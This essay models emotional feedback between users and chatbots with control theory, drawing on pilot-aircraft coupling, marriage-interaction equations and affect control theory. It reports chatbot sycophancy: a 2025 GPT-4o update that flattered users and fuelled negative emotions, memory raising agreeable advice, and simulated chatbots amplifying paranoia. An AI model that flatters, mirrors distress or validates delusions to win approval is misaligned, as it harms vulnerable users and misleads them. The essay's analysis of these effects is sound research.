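# Stability analysis of emotional feedback loops between people and chatbots

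## How a conversation forms a feedback loop, and what stability means

In a feedback loop, each party's output becomes the other's next input. A conversation between a person and a chatbot works this way. The user writes in some mood, the chatbot replies to what they wrote, and the reply leaves the user feeling somewhat better or worse when they write again. If the tone of the replies follows the tone of the messages, and the user's mood follows the tone of the replies, distress in one turn can carry over to the next, stronger or weaker than before.

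*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of between 2% and 24% for how common it is to use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice. Some users report feeling happier as a result. Press reports also describe delusions, suicides and violence in which a chatbot appeared to play a part, and two of the researchers have seen similar cases in British mental health clinics. Dohnány and colleagues argue that these cases arise from how the user and the chatbot act on each other, and that neither the user's psychology nor the software's defects can explain them alone.

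Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies systems of this kind. Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback introduces the idea with a thermostat, which compares the temperature of a room with a chosen value and switches the heating according to the difference. Its example of feedback gone wrong is the howl of a microphone with the amplification too high, where sound from the loudspeaker re-enters the microphone and comes out louder each time. The two loops differ in stability. The textbook defines a stable loop as one in which bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. An unstable loop swings more and more widely or runs away. Stable does not mean good, since a conversation that settles into steady misery is also stable.

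### Turns, weeks and retraining

The shortest loop runs from one message to the next. A language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, does not itself retain anything between messages. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as independent and stateless, so to continue a conversation, a developer must resend the earlier messages and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Working with messages* gives the same instruction. OpenAI can also store the history and resupply it automatically, but the model still processes the old text, and OpenAI bills for it as input. An angry message at turn 3 is therefore still part of the input at turn 30, unless the conversation has outgrown the context window (the most text a model can handle in one request) or a program has shortened it.

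*Technological folie à deux* describes this rereading as the channel through which a user's strengthened beliefs return to the chatbot and shape what it writes next. To illustrate this, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one copy playing a user with some degree of paranoia. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. Because a model played the user, the result is evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but hardly any evidence of how people do.

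*Gemma Needs Help* (2026), named after Google's Gemma, studied emotional instability in language models. The researchers gave a model impossible puzzles, told it after each attempt that it had failed, and scored its replies for expressed frustration. By the fifth turn, about 80% of replies scored 5 or more. When the researchers replaced all the model's earlier replies with a placeholder but kept the complaints, that share fell to about 14%, though the average score still rose from 1.7 to 3.4. In a separate control, they replaced the complaints with neutral prompts such as "Okay", and frustration no longer rose from turn to turn. So the complaints drove the rise, and much of the amplification came from the model rereading its own frustrated replies. The scores measure wording and are not evidence that the model felt anything, and no human mood was part of the loop.

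Memory extends the loop across weeks. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained a list of saved memories in April 2024 and, a year later, a background process that draws on past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version builds its picture of a user from many conversations, and OpenAI designed it with use over several years in mind. A setting lets the chatbot use past conversations to personalise later replies, according to an OpenAI help page. Someone who spends a bad month confiding in ChatGPT may therefore start a new chat with information from that month already in the input.

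Tests of chatbot memory have mostly measured sycophancy rather than emotional tone. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without context from those two weeks. A memory profile of the user raised overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout was affected by the raw conversations but not by the profile. GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, showed no significant change with either.

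Later work points the same way with smaller numbers. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation of something that called for correction. Across 14 models, a profile placed directly before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points. The test behind *PersistBench* (2026) ran in the other direction: switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though a failure rate of about 30% remained. (The automated judge could see the stored memories even when the model could not, which may have inflated that remainder.)

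Context length alone is a less likely cause, though the evidence conflicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that long stretches of neutral analytical text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, whereas Jain and colleagues found Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user. These experiments measured only one link of the loop, the effect of stored context on the reply, and did not follow what the user wrote next.

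The slowest loop runs through training. Developers commonly tune a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Users can supply this signal too. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) counts retraining as a loop only if the system's past output affects the data used to retrain it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings meet this condition because users can rate only replies that the model gave.

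The best-documented case dates from April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and data. The updated model flattered users, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. User approval therefore helped cause the problem and was also one of the checks meant to detect it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, four days after the rollout started.

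How strongly people prefer agreeable replies varies between datasets. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition under which tuning makes a model more agreeable. To a first approximation, agreeing replies must earn a higher average reward than other replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for such a preference in three collections of human judgments by measuring how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on rival replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether this slow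 loop reinforces or corrects agreement therefore depends a good deal on whom developers ask and how they ask.

### A two-equation model

Within a single conversation, training stands still and stored memory changes little. Both can enter a model of the turn-by-turn loop as fixed numbers. Let *u* be the user's distress at a given turn, counted from that person's ordinary level, and let *c* be how negative the chatbot's tone is. The simplest loop is then:

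c = m·u + p

next u = r·u + s·c

The number *m* is how strongly the chatbot mirrors (matches) the user's emotional tone. The number *p* is the tone the chatbot takes when the user is in an ordinary mood, and a negative *p* means a soothing tone. For the user, *r* is the share of distress that would last into the next turn whatever the chatbot's tone, and *s* is how strongly that tone affects the user.

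*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which studies delusional messages rather than mood, distinguishes four paths of influence in a conversation. Three correspond to quantities used here: the influence of human messages on later chatbot messages (*m*), of chatbot messages on later human ones (*s*), and of human messages on later human ones (*r*). The two equations leave out the fourth, the chatbot's influence on itself. This is a real omission, because blocking that influence made a large difference in the hidden-replies experiment. A designer can set *m* deliberately. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) describes a system that measures the style of each user message, including its sentiment, computes a target style for the reply and writes that target into the model's instructions. The designer chooses how closely the target follows the user. In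 most chatbots, mirroring is instead a by-product of training and context, so its size has to be measured.

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

next u = (r + s·m)·u + s·p

When *p* is zero, each turn multiplies distress by r + s·m, which we call the persistence. If the persistence is between −1 and 1, distress dies away. If it is above 1, distress grows. If it is below −1, distress swings from one side of normal to the other, further each time.

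Suppose, for illustration, that r = 0.6, s = 0.3 and m = 0.8; these values don't come from an experiment. Persistence is then 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.84, so a shock of 10 units shrinks to 8.4, then 7.1, 5.9 and 5.0, halving in about 4 turns. With no chatbot, or with one whose tone ignored the user's mood, persistence would be 0.6 and the half-life about 1.4 turns. Mirroring makes the bad mood last nearly three times as long, but the mood never escalates, so someone searching the transcript for a spiral would not find one.

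Engineers prefer to work with the loop gain, which is how much of a disturbance comes back after one trip round the loop. Suppose the chatbot's tone turns negative by one unit for one turn. That adds *s* to the user's distress at the next turn, r·s at the turn after, r²·s after that, and so on, for a total of s/(1 − r). The chatbot returns *m* times this amount, so the loop gain is s·m/(1 − r), or 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 in the example. A reinforcing loop settles when its gain is below 1, which is equivalent to persistence below 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems* gives the same limit for the howling microphone, where the combined gain of the outward and returning paths must stay below 1.

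The inverse of the loop gain is the gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop stopped settling. Here it is 1/0.6, or 1.67, which puts the limit at m = 1.33. The approach to that limit is uneven:

| Mirroring *m* | Persistence | Loop gain | Gain margin | What happens to a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | no limit | halves in 1.4 turns |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.67 | halves in 4 turns |
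| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.11 | halves in 17 turns |
| 1.4 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.95 | doubles in 35 turns |

At m = 1.4 distress grows by only 2% a turn. Over ten turns a shock of 10 becomes about 12, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in a conversation. Over a hundred turns it becomes 72, so a short test can miss an instability that a long conversation would reveal.

The margin also depends on both the user and the chatbot. If the original chatbot, with m = 0.8, talks with a user who broods more, with r = 0.8 instead of 0.6, persistence rises to 1.04 and the loop gain to 1.2. This user's low mood would grow, even though the first user's would fade with the same chatbot.

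Damping is whatever makes a disturbance die away. The user's own recovery is one source, since a low *r* shortens every shock. A chatbot can add more by growing calmer as the user grows more upset, which makes *m* negative. At m = −0.5, persistence drops to 0.45, so a shock loses more than half its size in one turn. *The Dynamics of Delusion* describes damping as a comparison of two rates, in which an exchange tends to calm down if the influence of a message decays faster than new messages of the same kind arrive.

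### The set point

With *p* back in the equation, distress settles at a set point, u = s·p/(1 − r − s·m), instead of fading to zero. At this level, distress stays the same from one turn to the next. In the example, a slightly gloomy baseline of p = 0.5 holds the user 0.94 units above their ordinary distress for as long as the conversation lasts, and a soothing baseline of p = −0.5 holds them 0.94 units below it. Without mirroring, the shift would be 0.375 units in either direction. The loop multiplies any constant push by 1/(1 − loop gain), here 2.5, and it would do the same to a lasting trouble in the user's life. The set point depends only on s, p, r and m, so it may be a level that nobody chose.

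When m exceeds 1.33, the resting level still exists, but users move away from it instead of toward it. With m = 1.4 and the soothing baseline of −0.5, the resting level is 7.5 units. A user who starts at 5 drifts downward, because the soothing tone outweighs the mirroring, while a user who starts at 10 drifts upward. This change at m = 1.33 is a simple case of a tipping point, an idea central to some models of belief.

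### Correction that comes late

A calming response can also cause trouble if it is aimed at a mood that has already passed. Thermostats have a similar problem because heaters and sensors lag. Åström and Murray's textbook explains that a good thermostat avoids large swings in temperature by turning the heating off a little before the room reaches the target. In a chat, the lag might come from a safeguard that reacts to the previous message, or from a memory summary that describes last week's mood.

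Suppose each turn's correction responds to distress one turn earlier:

next u = 0.6·u − k·(previous u)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. With k = 0.5, a shock of 10 is followed by distress levels of 6.0, −1.4, −3.8, −1.6, 1.0, 1.4. The user swings past normal and back, and the swings fade. With k = 1.1, the sequence is 6.0, −7.4, −11.0, 1.5, 13.1, 6.2, −10.7, −13.2, and each swing is larger than the last. Each correction pushed against the distress it responded to, but arrived after that distress had changed.

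Without the delay, a correction of the same strength would multiply distress by 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5 each turn, and the distress would soon vanish. Immediate correction keeps this loop stable up to k = 1.6, and a delay of one turn lowers the limit to 1. Longer chains of lags behave similarly. A textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a corrective loop with three lags in a row, which is stable only while its gain stays below 8. At a gain of 64, its oscillations grow exponentially.

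The danger is greatest when a conversation can escalate faster than developers can respond. Retraining can correct a model's average behaviour over days or months. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update quickly by that standard, but far too slowly to affect a conversation that escalated in one evening.

### Saturation

A growing loop always reaches a limit, because a reply can sound only so bleak and a rating scale has a top. Engineers call such a limit saturation. Without it, distress would grow to infinity. If m is again 1.4, *p* is zero, and the chatbot's tone cannot exceed 20 units, a shock of 10 grows by 2% a turn for about 18 turns, until the tone reaches its ceiling. After that, the chatbot adds the same 6 units each turn however upset the user becomes, and distress levels off at 15 as the user's own recovery catches up. This meets the textbook definition of bounded distress, although the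 user remains 50% more distressed than at the start.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a feedback loop between a chatbot and simulated students. One chatbot style raised a student's dependence score, which has a maximum of 1. Once the score passed 0.40, the student tended to send the same complaint again, and a language model acting as evaluator added about 0.42 each time. Two such increases were enough to reach the maximum, and nine of the simulated students finished there. Their scores stopped rising because the scale ends at 1, which is not evidence that the pressure on them had eased.

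Saturation is also why the sign of a loop does not determine whether it is stable. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* notes that limits on a response can stabilise a reinforcing loop, that corrective feedback does not guarantee stability, and that the same system can reinforce under some conditions and correct under others. Reinforcing loops can also be stable in a linear system, one whose responses stay in proportion to their inputs. The example with m = 0.8 is linear and reinforcing, and its shocks die away because the loop gain is only 0.6. The paper therefore overstates its case when it says that reinforcing feedback always destabilises a linear system. Whether a chatbot that mirrors sadness will deepen it depends on how strongly, and when, the person and the chatbot respond to each other.

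## The case for treating user and chatbot as one control system

Because the loop gain depends on both the user and the chatbot, it makes sense to study the two as one system. Engineers have treated pilots as part of feedback loops, and psychologists and sociologists have done the same for married couples and people acting out social roles, respectively. These precedents vary in how much evidence supports them and how closely they resemble a chat.

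### Pilots and aircraft

Doubts that a person can be modeled mathematically go back at least to 1930, when two aeronautical researchers, Crowley and Skan, wrote that a mathematical study of an aircraft under a pilot's control was almost impossible because the pilot would adapt to each new machine. McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote this objection in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, then describe how engineers overcame it by switching from looking for one fixed law of the pilot to looking for regularities in the pilot and aircraft together.

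In the standard experiment, a screen shows only the error, meaning the gap between where a simulated vehicle should be and where it is. The operator moves a stick to keep the gap at zero. If the stick sets how fast the vehicle turns, a trained pilot moves it in proportion to the error, about 0.14 seconds late. If the stick sets the vehicle's acceleration, so that the vehicle goes on turning after the stick returns to the centre, the same pilot responds to how fast the error is changing, and does so about 0.43 seconds late. The pilot's behaviour differs between the two vehicles, but near the frequencies that decide stability the combination has the same form:

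speed of the vehicle's correction now = ω × (the error τ seconds ago)

In the crossover model, pilot and aircraft together behave like an integrator with a delay, τ. An integrator is a system whose output changes at a rate proportional to its input. The crossover frequency, ω, is measured in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians). At ω = 3, a one-degree error makes the vehicle close the gap at three degrees a second.

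Delay threatens this loop as it did the late correction in a chat, and here engineers measure the danger in degrees. Imagine that the error swings from side to side in a regular wave. The integrator puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind, or 90 degrees, and the delay puts it further behind. At 180 degrees, half a cycle, the correction arrives after the error has changed sign and adds to the swing. This does most damage at the crossover frequency, because there the loop returns a disturbance at exactly its original size. The number of degrees still in hand at that frequency is the phase margin, which is the stability margin for delay:

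phase margin = 90° − (ω × τ, converted to degrees)

At 3 radians per second, a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces the phase margin by 43 degrees, to about 47. A delay of 0.5 seconds leaves about 4 degrees, and 0.52 seconds leaves none. McRuer and Krendel's fits to real operators are well within the limit. The fit for one vehicle was 4.75 radians per second with a delay of 0.18 seconds, and the fit for a harder one was 3.25 with 0.33. By this formula, the margins are about 41 and 29 degrees.

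The formula also implies that trying harder to reduce error brings the loop closer to instability. McRuer and Krendel show that when the target moves slowly, the squared error falls roughly with the square of the crossover frequency ω. A pilot who doubles ω from 3 to 6 therefore cuts the squared error to about a quarter, but with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the phase margin also falls from 47 degrees to 4.

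### Pilot-induced oscillation

When the margin runs out, the aircraft begins to swing and the pilot's corrections keep it swinging. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) treats these pilot-induced oscillations as instabilities of the closed loop formed by pilot and aircraft. The aircraft alone would ordinarily be stable, and the pilot may be highly experienced. In January 1960 the pilot of a T-38 trainer switched off a malfunctioning stabiliser and took over the corrections. Within about one cycle, the aircraft was pitching hard enough to produce forces of five times gravity in each direction. The forces rose to eight times gravity, close to the aircraft's design limits, and the oscillation ended only when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

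The report traced most severe cases to the design of the aircraft, including cases that investigators had put down to pilot error. Pilots can seldom find the right inputs in time, though an analyst can often identify them afterwards. The report also drops "induced" from the name to avoid presuming that the pilot is to blame. Press coverage of harmful chatbot conversations often looks for fault in either the user or the software, and this history is a good reason to examine the two together first.

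Delay was the most common cause. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997), an appendix to the same report, compares two test aircraft that were almost identical except for lag at high frequencies. With a pilot who responded purely in proportion to what he saw, the first stayed stable up to 6.17 radians per second and the second only up to 3.54. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), test flights of the first received ratings of 2, 2 and 3, while the second received 8, 10 and 8 and oscillated several times.

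The space shuttle provides a rough check on the arithmetic. On its last landing test, in October 1977, the prototype began to oscillate just above the runway. Spaceflight Now's *25th anniversary of first space shuttle landing test* attributes this to a time lag in the control system. Flight data in *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation* show the pilot's inputs oscillating at 3 to 3.5 radians per second. In the National Space Society's *This Space Available*, the pilot, Fred Haise, blamed control lag and the position of the cockpit, which together delayed his perception of the motion by about half a second. In the crossover model, a loop with a half-second delay loses stability at 3.1 radians per second. The agreement is partly luck, since the model omits a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move and Haise's figure may not cover every lag in the loop.

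NASA addressed the problem by adding a filter that adapts to the pilot's stick movements and reduces the severity of any oscillation, and by changing the landing procedure to make the task easier, rather than by finding better pilots (Powers, *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*). Another shuttle study, *Comparison of analytical predictions of longitudinal short period pilot-induced oscillations*, calculated how much total delay from pilot and control system the vehicle could tolerate. By 1974 engineers were using pilot models to diagnose problems found in test flights, to compare displays and control systems before building them, and to plan simulator experiments. McRuer and Krendel judged that the basic model was passing from research into routine use. Hess (1997), in *Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, later used a more detailed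 pilot model to predict both handling ratings and the frequencies at which oscillation was likely.

Some failures came without warning. A control surface can move only so fast, and beyond that speed it lags behind the stick. Saturation capped the escalation of a conversation in the previous section, but here the limit adds delay. The appendix estimates that a pilot who moves the stick 10 to 20% further can lose a phase margin of 25 degrees all at once. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes an F-14 that testers flew towards a refuelling tanker in stages, using a backup system with slower control surfaces. It handled well until about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it swung violently and ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. The gradual approach had not revealed the problem because, as a later flight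 showed, the pilot stopped keeping formation with the tanker in the last seconds, aimed at the basket and tripled the size of his inputs. A chatbot that behaves well in a hundred calm conversations may likewise not have faced the conditions that matter.

The comparison with piloting holds only in part. Pilot and designer agree on the target, and a display shows the error continuously. A user who comes to a chatbot in a low mood has no agreed level of distress to hold, and may want to vent, be contradicted or pass the time. The piloting task is also fast and continuous, whereas a chat moves in turns that last from seconds to hours. The pilots in these experiments were well trained, highly motivated and paying full attention, and the model applies only if their behaviour stays statistically steady for at least five to ten seconds. Most important, the simple law emerges because pilots adjust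 themselves until the loop works well, and a distressed user need not adjust in that direction. These differences give little reason to expect a crossover model of conversation, and a delay in seconds does not translate into a delay in turns. But two well-behaved parts can still make an unstable whole, because that finding does not depend on any of these features of piloting.

### Couples in conversation

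Married couples come much closer to the case of a chatbot. They take turns, they express emotion, and nobody sets them a target. The psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray, with colleagues, modelled their arguments in the 1990s and published a full account in *The Mathematics of Marriage* (2002). The first data came from 73 couples, whom Gottman and Robert Levenson had filmed in 1983 as they discussed a disagreement for 15 minutes. Observers scored each turn of speech by counting positive features and subtracting negative ones. For a wife's score W and a husband's score H, the model is:

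next W = a + r₁·W + I(H)

next H = b + r₂·H + J(W)

The constants *a* and *b* are what each partner contributes regardless of earlier scores. The numbers r₁ and r₂ measure emotional inertia, the share of a partner's own last score that carries over. The influence functions *I* and *J* give the effect of the other partner's last score. They need not be straight lines, so a negative remark can have more effect than an equally positive one. The loop in the previous section is a special case in which one partner has no inertia and both influence functions are straight lines.

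To separate the terms, the researchers assumed that a neutral remark has no influence. Turns that follow a partner's score of zero then depend only on the constant and the inertia, so the researchers can estimate both from those turns. They can then subtract these effects from the remaining turns and treat what is left as influence.

The equations have two kinds of resting state, or set point. The uninfluenced state is where a partner would settle if the other had no effect, and for the wife it is a/(1 − r₁). The influenced state is where the two settle together. Suppose two identical partners each have a constant of 0.5 and inertia of 0.5, and each gains 0.3 points for every point in the other's score (the numbers are invented). Alone, each would settle at 0.5/0.5 = 1. Together, they would settle at 0.5/(1 − 0.5 − 0.3) = 2.5. With a constant of −0.5, the same influence would lower them from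 −1 to −2.5. A pair's mood can thus be much better or worse than either partner's would be alone.

A curved or stepped influence function can create several influenced states. Suppose the constant is zero, inertia is still 0.5, and each partner's score gains a point when the other's is at least 1, loses a point when it is −1 or lower, and is otherwise unaffected by it. The couple can then settle at 2, 0 or −2. If both start at 1.2, they climb towards 2, but if both start at 0.8, they fade to 0. A small difference in how an evening begins could therefore determine whether the same two people have a warm evening or a flat one.

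Gottman's group became famous for predicting divorce, with accuracies of around 90% in several studies, not all of which used these equations. Critics objected that the group had generally fitted its formulas and measured their accuracy on the same couples. *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (Heyman and Slep, 2001) demonstrated the problem with a separate survey, in which a formula that looked impressive on one half of the sample did far worse on the other half. In the original study, only about one couple in eight had divorced after four years, and the model assigns eight numbers to every couple if each influence function has two slopes. With so few divorces and so many numbers, some combination is likely to separate the divorced couples from the rest by chance.

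The criticism is strong, but it concerns what happens to a marriage years later. The equations could still describe a conversation correctly, and we can test this directly by fitting them to the first part of the conversation and predicting the rest. Any such model of chat should have to pass the same test. If a model reproduces a transcript it was fitted to, that is very little evidence for the model, particularly if the transcript is from one of the notorious cases.

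The lack of a target is not a problem for this model, which predicts where a pair will settle without assuming that anyone is steering. Its turn-by-turn structure also suits conversation with a chatbot. But a chatbot differs from a spouse, who has moods and a body, gets tired, and has a stake in the outcome. A chatbot's apparent inertia comes from rereading its earlier replies, so the inertia may depend on the length of the history in a way that one fixed number cannot capture. The scores are based on what observers saw and heard, so they are closer to a sentiment score than to a measure of what either partner felt.

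### Impressions as an error signal

Affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise began to develop in the 1970s, is based directly on the idea of a control system and gives conversation a target. People in a given culture share rough expectations about what a friend, a doctor or a child is like, and the theory holds that they act to keep events in line with those expectations.

Researchers measure the expectations on three scales. Evaluation runs from bad to good, potency from weak to powerful, and activity from quiet to lively. An event creates a new impression of those involved, and deflection is the squared distance between the expected values and the current ones:

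deflection = (difference in evaluation)² + (difference in potency)² + (difference in activity)²

The full theory adds up these squares for the person acting, the act and the person acted on. Equations estimated from survey ratings predict the impression each event will leave. Deflection is the error signal, and the shared expectation is the set point.

This example uses invented values and covers only the user's side. A user thinks of herself as a student, with an expected profile of 1.5 for evaluation, 0.3 for potency and 0.8 for activity. A contemptuous reply from a chatbot leaves an impression of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.8. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the deflection is 2. The theory predicts that she will do something to reduce it, perhaps by objecting or by deciding that the chatbot isn't qualified to judge her. An encouraging reply that leaves an impression of 1.7, 0.5 and 0.8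 produces a deflection of only 0.08, which she has no need to reduce.

Now suppose she thinks of herself as a failure, with an expected profile of −1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Warm praise might leave an impression of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, for a deflection of 5. A reply that agreed with her low opinion of herself might leave an impression of −1.5, −2 and −0.5, for a deflection of 0.25. A chatbot that minimised deflection would therefore agree with her, and the loop would settle quickly at a set point that nobody should want for her.

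That possibility matters because researchers have proposed building the theory into chatbots. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) suggest that a chatbot could generate several candidate replies and a software filter could calculate the deflection of each, rejecting any above a threshold. They point out that the equations are public, so outsiders could check why the filter rejected a reply. They also cite work in which responses informed by the theory suited the situation better than ChatGPT's.

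Their other proposal concerns reminders that a companion is not human, which governments have called for. If a user has been treating a chatbot as a girlfriend, an abrupt statement that it is an AI could produce a large deflection, which Campos-Castillo and colleagues suggest might contribute to distress. They recommend studying a gradual change of role, from girlfriend to friend to personal assistant to AI. This is a hypothesis, and they offer no trial of it.

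Both proposals depend on the labels. In the paper's example, sexual role-play has low deflection when the system labels the pair as girlfriend and boyfriend, but high deflection when it labels the user as a child. A filter that did not know the user's age would therefore let through what it should stop. The expectations come largely from surveys of college students, and Campos-Castillo and colleagues call for data on minors and minority groups before anyone relies on these expectations. Deflection also measures only whether a situation matches people's expectations, and a conversation can match them perfectly while the user gets steadily sadder. A developer who wanted to damp distress would have to set that target separately.

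### What the approach offers for chatbots

Whether a chatbot is too warm or too gloomy has no general answer. A loop model replaces that question with one that can be answered, at least in principle: whether the chatbot's loop gain with a certain kind of user is above or below the threshold of 1, and how far below. According to the pilot work, a system close to its threshold can look healthy under light demands.

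The approach also shows how similar-sounding remedies differ. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time for the example user and chatbot from the previous section (r = 0.6, s = 0.3, m = 0.8), with a slightly gloomy baseline of p = 0.5.

| Change | Loop gain | A shock halves in | Resting distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 4.0 turns | 0.94 |
| Halve the baseline gloom, *p* | 0.60 | 4.0 turns | 0.47 |
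| Halve the mirroring, *m* | 0.30 | 2.1 turns | 0.54 |
| Halve the user's sensitivity to tone, *s* | 0.30 | 2.1 turns | 0.27 |
| Lower the user's carry-over of distress, *r*, to 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.6 turns | 0.42 |

A more soothing baseline improves the level at which the user settles but doesn't shorten a bad spell. Less mirroring improves that level and also shortens bad spells. The last two rows concern the user. A friend's company or a night's sleep might lower *r*, and a reminder of what a chatbot is might lower *s*, though the table cannot show whether either works. Another option is to leave the loop, which is what saved the T-38. A user can do this by ending the conversation.

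Stability also depends on delay. The earlier correction of strength 0.5 produced swings that faded when it came one turn late, but if it came six turns late, the user would swing up and down without settling. A late safeguard can therefore be worse than none, so designers need to know how old the information behind each safeguard is.

The best argument for this approach is that researchers can measure the chatbot's half of the system. A researcher can write ten versions of a message that report the same facts in tones from cheerful to despairing, send each version to a chatbot a few hundred times, and score the tone of the replies. The slope of the replies' tone against the messages' tone estimates *m*, the tone of the replies to a neutral message estimates *p*, and flattening at the extremes indicates saturation. The researcher can then repeat the test with longer histories to measure how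 much the chatbot's own earlier replies contribute. An experiment that hid a model's earlier replies from it has already done this for frustration. Researchers couldn't run the same test on a husband or wife, who would remember earlier trials and object to the procedure.

Developers can also adjust the chatbot's half of the loop by changing its mirroring, through a setting like the one in Brandt's system, through instructions or through training. NASA took this approach with the shuttle when it put a filter in the machine and left the pilots' reflexes alone. The user's half can be studied by a method like one McRuer and Krendel describe, a tracking task in which the vehicle grows steadily more unstable until the operator loses control. Researchers can estimate the operator's delay from the point at which control is lost, and laboratories have used this measure to study the effects of alcohol,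 other drugs and fatigue. Similarly, a researcher who varies a chatbot's mirroring by known amounts can learn about the user's half from how the user's messages change. With people in distress, only small variations well inside the stability margin would be ethical, so the estimates would be rough.

These measurements describe one version of one model and may not hold after the next update. A slope estimated from scripted messages may not apply to real users' messages, which can be rambling and ambiguous. A calm, kind reply to bad news can also score as negative in sentiment because it repeats the news, which would make the mirroring look stronger than it is.

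Even so, a developer might manage without an exact model of each user. Under the small-gain theorem from control engineering, a loop settles if the largest possible response of one part, multiplied by the largest possible response of the other, is less than 1. This holds whatever the delay, even when the responses are not proportional to their inputs. In the two-equation model, the user's total response to one unit of chatbot tone is s/(1 − r), which is 0.75 for the illustrative user and 1.5 for the one who broods. If researchers could show that hardly anyone exceeds 3, a chatbot with mirroring below one third would avoid runaway distress with nearly all users. In the delayed example, the theorem guarantees that any correction weaker than 0.4 settles, however late it comes.

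The guarantee is conservative and rules out some stronger corrections that would work. It also covers only escalation within the loop, so a user could still settle at a bad level. But the designer needs only a single upper limit for people instead of a full description of them. Critics of the approach question most strongly whether people are steady enough for anyone to measure even that limit.

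## The case for models of belief with tipping points

Even if a user and a chatbot form a feedback loop, a fixed gain may not describe it. At any given gain, a linear loop has one resting level, and either every user returns to it or every user moves away. The reported cases look more varied. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Most users come to no such harm, and a linear model can attribute this only to differences between users. A model with a tipping point can produce both outcomes from the same person and the same chatbot, because above the threshold it has more than one resting state, and a small difference at the start can determine which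 one the user reaches.

### The spiral in words

The first accounts of such spirals used words rather than equations. Dohnány and colleagues call the process bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a worry, and a chatbot trained on people's approval confidently validates it. The user takes this as outside confirmation, and the stronger belief then shapes the chatbot's next reply. The user contributes confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief), motivated reasoning (reasoning toward a comforting conclusion) and a readiness to treat software as a person.

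On this account, the loop also deepens the user's attachment to the chatbot and can leave the user more isolated. This is a problem for the two-equation model, which treats the user's carry-over of distress and sensitivity to the chatbot as fixed. When a belief leads someone to stop seeing friends, it removes a source of damping and so changes the loop that produced it.

The simulations by Dohnány and colleagues support a weaker claim. Each of the 300 conversations began with the user complaining that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. GPT-4o-mini played both parties and rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The researchers told the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia, so part of the amplification came from their instructions. The regression coefficient was 0.45 from the user's paranoia to the chatbot's next message and 0.37 from the chatbot's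 to the user's. Their product is about 0.17. In the two-equation model, a loop with that product still settles if the user carries over less than 83% of their paranoia from one turn to the next. Influence in both directions is therefore not enough to cause a runaway, and a linear regression could not have revealed a tipping point.

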